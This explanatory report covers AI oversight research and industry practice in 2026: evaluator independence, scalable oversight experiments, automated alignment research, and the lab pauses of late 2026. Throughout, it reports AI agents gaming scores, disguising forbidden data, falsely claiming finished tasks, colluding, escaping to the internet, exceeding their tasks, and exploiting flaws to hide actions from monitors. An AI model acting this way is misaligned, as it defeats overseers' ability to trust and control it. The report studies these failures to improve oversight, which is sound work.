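Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

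METR has removed the most obvious part of that conflict by accepting no payment for its risk assessments (METR's *Featured Research*). It is funded by donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months. Anthropic also requires that its evaluators hold no shares in it and receive no funding from it (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*).

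But METR does accept free access to the companies' models, which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. This access could be worth a lot of money at the scale evaluators now run agents. METR depends even more on the companies' permission to see what others can't. Its donors support it largely because of what it can see, so a company that withdrew its access would take away much of METR's reason to exist, and an evaluator would know this even if no one threatened it.

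The evidence so far suggests that METR has resisted the pressure. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, including its sample size and the framing of the questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before, and METR again contradicted the company in public. A company that wanted an uncritical evaluator would have chosen a different one. Still, Anthropic was then promoting itself as the lab that welcomes scrutiny, and nobody has seen what happens when an evaluator's finding would stop a major release.

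The field is also small, and its members know one another. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. METR grew out of the non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Goodfire, a commercial company that will study OpenAI's models, has taken investment from Anthropic, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. METR assesses companies, advises them on their safety frameworks, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. None of this shows that anyone has slanted a finding. The skills are rare, and excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people able to do the work. But these evaluators share training, friends and assumptions, so they are likely to miss the same problems.

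METR has tried to make up for this with disclosure. Its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo meet the proposal on openness better than the one on private interviews.

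Disclosure leaves the choice of evaluator with the company, and only somebody else can change that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of each risk report, but it did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A regulator could also assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the companies, which would protect evaluators who reported unfavorable findings.

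The companies legitimately worry that every outsider with deep access is another way for secrets to leak. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds confidential data from several rival labs is an attractive target, and its security has to match theirs.

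### Work that the staff cannot follow

All these checks assume that an evaluator with enough access and time could understand what she sees. Understanding the evidence was already difficult in 2026, when people still led the research. Much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail.

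METR's usual ways of measuring AI are also becoming less useful. It rates models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person, but by May it could hardly rate the strongest one, as the title of The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* indicates. It had also run a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls that method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, which were probably the tasks where the effect was largest. Measuring how much AI adds requires people who will still work without it, and they are becoming hard to find.

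Some checks don't require anyone to understand the system's work. An auditor can determine whether the records are complete, whether staff stopped a run within 30 minutes of an alarm, and whether a model went into use before its review was finished. She can also test the safeguards by attacking them. METR did this at Anthropic in March, and with Redwood Research at OpenAI in October. Each exercise took three weeks and revealed new weaknesses in the systems that monitor agents. Checks like these would have caught many of the failures of July 2026, when the worst mistakes were ordinary ones. They should remain somewhat useful for stronger models, although a model smarter than people may defeat a monitor that human attackers could not.

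Other questions depend on the content of the work. If Claude proposes a new training method, an evaluator may need to know whether the method also makes the next model harder to control. Today she can read the proposal, ask the researchers who approved it, and find out whether any of them objected. Von Arx says that employees help outside reviewers find their blind spots. But if the employees don't understand the proposal, they have no private doubts to share, and an evaluator with the same access will understand it no better than they do.

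Anthropic has warned investors that parts of its AI development may reach this point. An evaluator could still measure the results, but a hidden flaw in a model may not show up in them until it does harm. To check the work itself, she would need another AI model to explain it to her, as METR and Redwood did with the July transcripts, and she would have the same difficulty ruling out that this model had misled her.

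## Experiments on supervising systems stronger than the supervisor

An evaluator who needs one AI model to explain another's work is relying on a system she can't fully check. Ordinary training assumes people can check a model's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, people compare the model's answers, and the company trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. This works as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow, a reviewer's approval shows only that the code looks good.

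Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judge the work of a stronger system. Researchers test these methods on a small scale by having a weak supervisor, such as a small model or a non-expert, supervise a stronger model. They choose questions whose answers they already know, hide the answers from the supervisor, and use them afterwards to measure how well the supervision worked.

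### A small model teaching a large one

OpenAI's Superalignment team published the best-known experiment of this kind in December 2023, five months before the company disbanded the team. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small supervisor model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger student model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The largest student was a pretrained version of GPT-4, and the weakest supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2.

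The large model could simply have learned to copy the small one's errors. The researchers hoped that it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so that even poor labels would be enough to show it which task to do. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose a small model answers 60% of the questions correctly, and a large model answers 90% correctly after training on correct labels (the strong ceiling) but 75% after training on the small model's labels. The large model has then closed half of the gap between the small model and the strong ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model is no more accurate than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means that it is as accurate as it would be after training on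 correct labels.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Gap recovered with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Typically about half for GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some stronger ones | Higher, using intermediate models as steps |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | 30–40%, but only by consulting the correct answers during training |

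The best method for language tasks rewarded the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the most unequal pair of models, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the largest.

The result for chatbot answers is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on predicting people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers could find the best point to stop training only by checking the correct answers, which nobody supervising a superhuman model would have.

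They also gave two reasons to think their results were too optimistic. First, large models seem to have difficulty imitating small models' errors, but a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including when they are wrong. It might learn to tell its supervisors what they already believe. Second, GPT-4's pretraining data probably included many examples of people doing these tasks well. There would be no such examples of a superhuman ability, so it might be harder to bring out.

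Even a high PGR can leave a dangerous number of errors. In the example above, a PGR of 0.8 would mean 84% accuracy, so the large model would be wrong 16% of the time instead of 10%. If it learned the extra errors from its supervisor, the supervisor would probably not notice them.

### Games between overseers and attackers

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the large model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied supervision as a contest in which a stronger model tries to defeat a weaker one. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the attacker's rating is higher than the overseer's by D points, the overseer's chance of winning is

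1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this is 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. The researchers had pairs of models play four games and gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an attacker. They used these results to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an attacker with a general rating 400 points higher.

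| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which other player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the attacker has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |
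| Plain Elo prediction | Win a game in which neither role has an advantage | 9.1% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, even though it makes Debate look much safer than the other games. In those games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. These figures are estimates from fitted curves, and they already include any benefit the overseer could get from using intermediate models to close the gap.

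A 400-point gap in general rating doesn't always produce the same gap in a particular game. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers, mostly because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked as intended, while overseers found working flaws at about the same rate regardless of which model wrote them. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the attacker.

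They also worked out when a chain of overseers is better than a single one. In a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every check must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each check. The table below applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that general ability helps both roles equally. The left column shows the overseer's advantage, which is how much higher its rating in the game would be than its opponent's if both had the same general ability.

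| Overseer's advantage | One check | Two checks | Four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Adding checks helps only if the task favours the overseer, and too many checks make things worse again. Even a 94% chance of success isn't very reassuring if a company has to repeat the process. If each generation of models carries a 6% chance of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding failure drops to about half after 11 generations. A lab that produced a new generation every three months would reach that point in under three years.

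Engels and colleagues caution that their games are much simpler than real oversight. The attackers were ordinary models instructed to deceive, a person could often see the flaws these models put into the code, and a model that acts out an escape in a game might not manage a real one. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often a lab would lose control. The arithmetic of the chain doesn't depend on the details of the games, though a failure at one check could make the next check more likely to fail.

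### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a clever debater's argument could still recognise it when an equally clever opponent pointed it out. By 2026 researchers better understood when this works.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic then said whether it agreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five model pairings, this judge scored significantly higher, by 7 to 16 points, than a judge that heard only from the solver. The score combines success at recognising right and wrong solutions, and judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong solutions. In one of these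 three pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, against 62.5% for the stronger model.

Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solutions less after receiving a critique, accepting the critic's view when it should have tested it. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement in any pairing, so a single independent critique may be enough. A lab could measure beforehand whether its critic is good enough and its judge careful enough, but only on problems with known answers.

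Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for expert knowledge. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%, while weaker AI judges sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. The paper also reports that the benefit to people carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect. An accuracy of 58% is also far too low for approving a dangerous system.

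Very weak judges may do better when the strong models cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and a judge assesses the outcome. The weakest judges scored 6.3% higher on average than they did with debate, but the two stronger groups of judges scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower. The comparison used only one pair of models to work through disagreements, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both much less capable than the best models by 2026.

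Cooperation also removes debate's main protection. If both models share a blind spot, or both try to mislead the judge, they can agree on a wrong answer and the judge will see no sign of the error. Engels and colleagues worried that advanced debaters might collude even when they were supposed to oppose each other. OpenAI's agents cooperated readily during the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

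### Using AI to make its successors safe

Debate still leaves the verdict to a weak judge. A more ambitious plan would have AI do much of the safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team had something like this in mind when it set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two AISI colleagues, including Irving, describes one version of the plan and then criticises it.

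1. A company builds agents that can do experimental safety research about as well as people, and confirms that they aren't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. People and agents together study how to align a slightly more capable model, and estimate the probability that it is scheming.
3. If the probability is low enough, the new model joins the research on its own successor, and people hand over more of the work each time.

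The plan is attractive because nobody has to supervise a system far above their own level. It would also let safety research speed up along with the rest of AI research. But this is another plan in which each step depends on the one before, so every estimate has to be right, and a mistake about one model affects the research on all later ones.

Anthropic has carried out the most relevant experiments. In the first, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the copies reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

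The best method also worked fairly well on tasks the agents hadn't seen, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method helped in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tried only that one method and scored it in a simple way. Anthropic thinks the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

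The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. A larger difficulty is that the agents were looking for ways to supervise a model without an answer key, but they tested their ideas on a server that scored them against the correct answers.

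### Ten alignment failures

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an automated agent could reduce several kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including flattery and political bias. In a larger Anthropic study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure. These included deception, power seeking, giving in to jailbreaks, inventing facts, and finding loopholes in a task instead of doing what the user wants.

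For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't adjust its explanation to fit them. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and tried again. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

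The researchers scored each method on three to five tests for each failure. For each test, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also hid one test for each failure from the agents, and rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

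The agents reduced all ten failures, and for each one the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Methods chosen for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all the audits in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over a longer conversation. Anthropic at first described the methods as preserving the models' general abilities. In a later version, Chen and colleagues wrote "largely preserving", which is fairer because three tests can't cover everything a model does.

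For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures these people worked on. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. But the two groups worked under very different conditions.

| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
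|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours for five agents | Up to eight hours for each idea |
| Could test and revise their methods | Yes | No |
| Number of attempts | About 150 scored methods for each failure | 30 ideas for seven failures |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent | $150 per person |

Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because anyone who could test 150 methods and keep the best would probably beat their own first idea, and because some of the winning scores will have been lucky. They also started some of the agents with human ideas and found no improvement. The study does show that agents can try many reasonable methods at very low cost, which is useful even if a good researcher with the same feedback would have done as well.

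In these experiments, the researcher was also much stronger than the system it was fixing, which is the reverse of weak supervision. Opus 4.8 worked on models with about two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In a smaller experiment that came closer to weak supervision, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% in an automated audit covering the ten failures, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was only two points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 against 158), and it had a score to aim at.

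AI does research much better on some tasks than on others, even when researchers can measure success. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares methods designed by agents with the best human methods on six tasks, in 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material. The agents matched or beat the best human method in eight of the 12 combinations that involved recognising emotions in text, but in only two of the 60 that involved the other five tasks.

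### Doubts about the AI scientist

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* in early 2025 that an "AI scientist" would not solve the safety problem. Relying on one seems to require a period in which AI can do expert research but companies haven't yet put powerful agents to work in the world. Barak doubts there will be such a period, because AI abilities improve unevenly and many competing companies deploy their systems as they go.

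He also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve the problem, and expects safety to need many imperfect layers of defence that companies have to build and maintain. Computer security shows how slowly that can go. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Even if an AI scientist made a great discovery, companies might still take years to apply it.

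Events since then support Barak's point about timing. In 2026 people still led the research at Anthropic, but agents from several companies could already break into real organisations. His argument is weaker against the gradual plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough or a quiet period. Barak agrees that AI should do more and more safety research. He advises spending a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power on safety at all times, instead of waiting for an AI scientist. OpenAI's 20% pledge to its Superalignment team was a limited promise of this kind.

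Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, has raised a different objection. A company following the plan must decide at every step whether its evidence is good enough to continue, and it must be able to stop, perhaps for a long time, if it isn't. He thinks this takes an organisation with the habits of an aircraft carrier or a well-run nuclear plant. He doesn't think leaders who sincerely worry about catastrophe are enough, and he said his own team, which works quickly and tolerates mistakes, would have to change a great deal before anyone should trust it with such a project.

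Training and obvious danger don't guarantee these habits either. One of Arnold's readers described a high-security laboratory where his wife had worked with dangerous viruses. Highly educated staff who had passed a safety exam put off replacing filters and batteries when their protective suits warned them to. The reader thought they had grown careless because nothing bad had happened. This is a single second-hand story, but OpenAI's staff were similarly relaxed about the agents' message board in June 2026.

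Arnold's objection applies even if the research methods are excellent. Suppose a company's safety assessment catches 90% of dangerous models, but managers stop after only half of its warnings. The company then avoids only 45% of dangerous models, and even a perfect assessment would raise that only to 50%. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause makes it hard to assume that managers would always stop.

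### Research without an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent sabotages it and managers are willing to stop. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy* ones, where they can't. Judging a new model's safety from twenty experiments is fuzzy, and people may misjudge it in ways they don't notice. Most sciences eventually correct such mistakes because later experiments or practical failures expose them. But wrongly judging a powerful model to be safe might lead to irreversible harm before anyone discovers the error.

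Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make these mistakes harder to catch. Training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models also sometimes misreport their work. According to documents from their developers that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

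Even correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose a company runs ten tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 50% chance of missing the problem. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten fail because of a shared mistake, such as believing that the model can't recognise a test, the chance that they all miss the problem rises to about 10%.

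Anthropic's experiments suggest that automated researchers will often share mistakes. In the August study, 98% of the methods the agents proposed against flattery used the same basic approach, and 95% of those against power seeking did. In the April study, the agents soon settled on similar ideas unless researchers gave each one a different starting point. Adding more agents may not help. Anthropic has also found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

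People can catch some of these problems by reading what the agents write while they work. Chen and colleagues used Claude to search the records of 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others had disguised forbidden training data so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. But the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating. The same model also did both the research and the search for cheating, so it may have missed the kinds it was bad at recognising.

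This kind of check depends on monitorability, or how well observers can follow a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models. If the trend continues, reviewers will have less evidence to work with as agents take over more of the research. Chen and colleagues suggest having automated researchers work on making models easier to monitor, since tests of monitorability already exist. However, a model that learns to score well on these tests may only have learned to write reasoning that looks honest.

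Developers also have to know about a failure before they can measure it. Anthropic's checks did not include a hacking test with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution until after Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in a similar situation. An automated researcher could now work on that problem for as many hours as the company can pay for, but it couldn't have done so before the attack because nobody had written the test. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those because each attempt takes so long to evaluate.

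So far, researchers have shown that weak supervisors can get good work from stronger models, and that AI can find better training methods, on tasks whose answers people can check. This covers much useful safety work, including the ten failures in the August study. Nobody has shown the same for judging whether a superhuman system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to get there. The first is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. This has had mixed results even between ordinary subjects. Anthropic's second-best method, for example, helped with mathematics but harmed coding, which Anthropic discovered because it had the correct answers for both. The second is to break the hard judgements into smaller ones that people can check, but someone still has to combine them, and that is where the shared mistakes arise.

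## The pauses and limits that labs announced in late 2026

If nobody yet knows how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, a company can at least take longer to build one. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, but by the end of November it had postponed training its next model. By then OpenAI had interrupted training twice and shelved a release. These delays are the best recent evidence that AI labs will give up some speed for safety. Both companies then proposed limits on the whole industry.

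### Four delays

In each case the developer alone decided to stop, and it kept the decision about when to carry on.

| What stopped | When | Trigger | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Nothing beyond OpenAI's own account |
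| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training used a configuration error to reach the internet | METR and Redwood had tested OpenAI's monitoring, but had not verified the repairs |
| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September, with no end date | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | That the model was not on sale, but not the test results |
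| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic, which wanted better security and alignment first | A mention in its prospectus, but not the dates |

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face breach was broader than the two-week pause. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training containers, the isolated packages in which agents execute code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause in RL training but gives no start or end date. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to see how the models behaved, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI said elsewhere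 that the pause did not halt all research.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI's work more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If its supply of chips is fixed, 100 chips can then do only the work of about 83. Losing one-sixth of capacity is equivalent to stopping this work for two months every year, for as long as the monitoring continues.

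The September pause went further, since it covered testing and internal use as well as training. OpenAI had also just disclosed that agents collecting data from American government websites had gone beyond their tasks and had found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and faulty settings in OpenAI's own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

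OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It disclosed this 22 days later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood had reported a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. By contrast, when Boeing's 787 had battery trouble in 2013, the FAA, rather than Boeing, decided when the aircraft could fly again.

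Everything known about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried. Shelving a finished model gives up revenue immediately, so it was probably a larger sacrifice than the 11 days. But work on later models continued, and by 22 November OpenAI's published chart of its models included GPT-6.2 and an even stronger internal model.

Each of OpenAI's three decisions followed an intrusion, an escape or a bad test result. The decisions show that the company will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, at least long enough to fix it. Anthropic says it acted without any such trigger, which would be better evidence of caution if outsiders could confirm it.

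### Whether Anthropic's delay was real, and what it cost

Dario Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November in an essay on his website. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against weight theft than it could then provide. Moving staff to this work helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic did not say how many were serious. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it is better at detecting misuse. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will extend the training delay.

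Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He puts their lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of it. The loss may have been smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI had also lost several weeks.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether anyone could tell the pause from "safety-washing". Labs alternate between pretraining and later stages of training, so Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and had other uses for its chips anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

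The announcement is also imprecise about the length of the delay. A run moved from 20 November to 1 January would be six weeks late, but one moved from 1 November to 31 January would be 13 weeks late. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts.

The best evidence that the delay happened is Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The 26 October version, as quoted by Tech Trenches, says that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits from investors, so even Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something. The essay gives a longer delay and adds alignment as a reason. Both accounts can be true,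 but there is less evidence for the part about alignment.

The prospectus also warns investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the prospectus also says Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such sentences to prevent lawsuits, and this one doesn't show that the call was insincere. But it does mean a shareholder or regulator could not treat the September essay as a commitment about Anthropic's own schedule.

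Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches suspects a pattern in which the company's warnings coincide with product launches and fundraising. The dates are accurate but prove little, because Anthropic had so many such events that autumn. Of the 80 days between Amodei's first essay on pacing, on 12 September, and his second, 75 fell within two weeks of a model launch, the filing of the prospectus or the listing. The 7 or 8% rise in the share price on the morning of the essay also proves little, because a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

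In October, Politico reported on a draft law that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. As Tech Trenches describes the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise the part about state law. The draft is hard to reconcile with the November essay, in which Amodei argues that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the company may ask for more in public than in private. Its next draft should show which.

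### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. The breach did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

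He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Some agreements between companies would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to hold back.

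Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when FLI called for one in an open letter, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone well enough to be worth studying. Today's models can do both well enough, and he believes "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spend the time on alignment.

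In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he wants to keep building AI. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on what safeguards people add, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that the odds are fixed, and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

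The July breach supports part of this, since better passwords and a prompt response to the first alarm would have prevented much of it. But good practice with today's agents doesn't show that good practice will be enough for systems whose work nobody can check. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that it will be without arguing for it, and never explains how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. The promise to stop has the same gap, because it depends on the company recognising that its own strategy has failed and names no test result that would show this.

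Amodei calls that strategy the "Race to the Top". Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible methods are practical, and then let competition spread them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they didn't choose. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

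thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. If the safest practice anyone has reached is still inadequate, that is a poor trade. And since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively, the example doesn't require Anthropic to lead. thezvi also worries that applicants might praise whatever Anthropic wants to hear, and so give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

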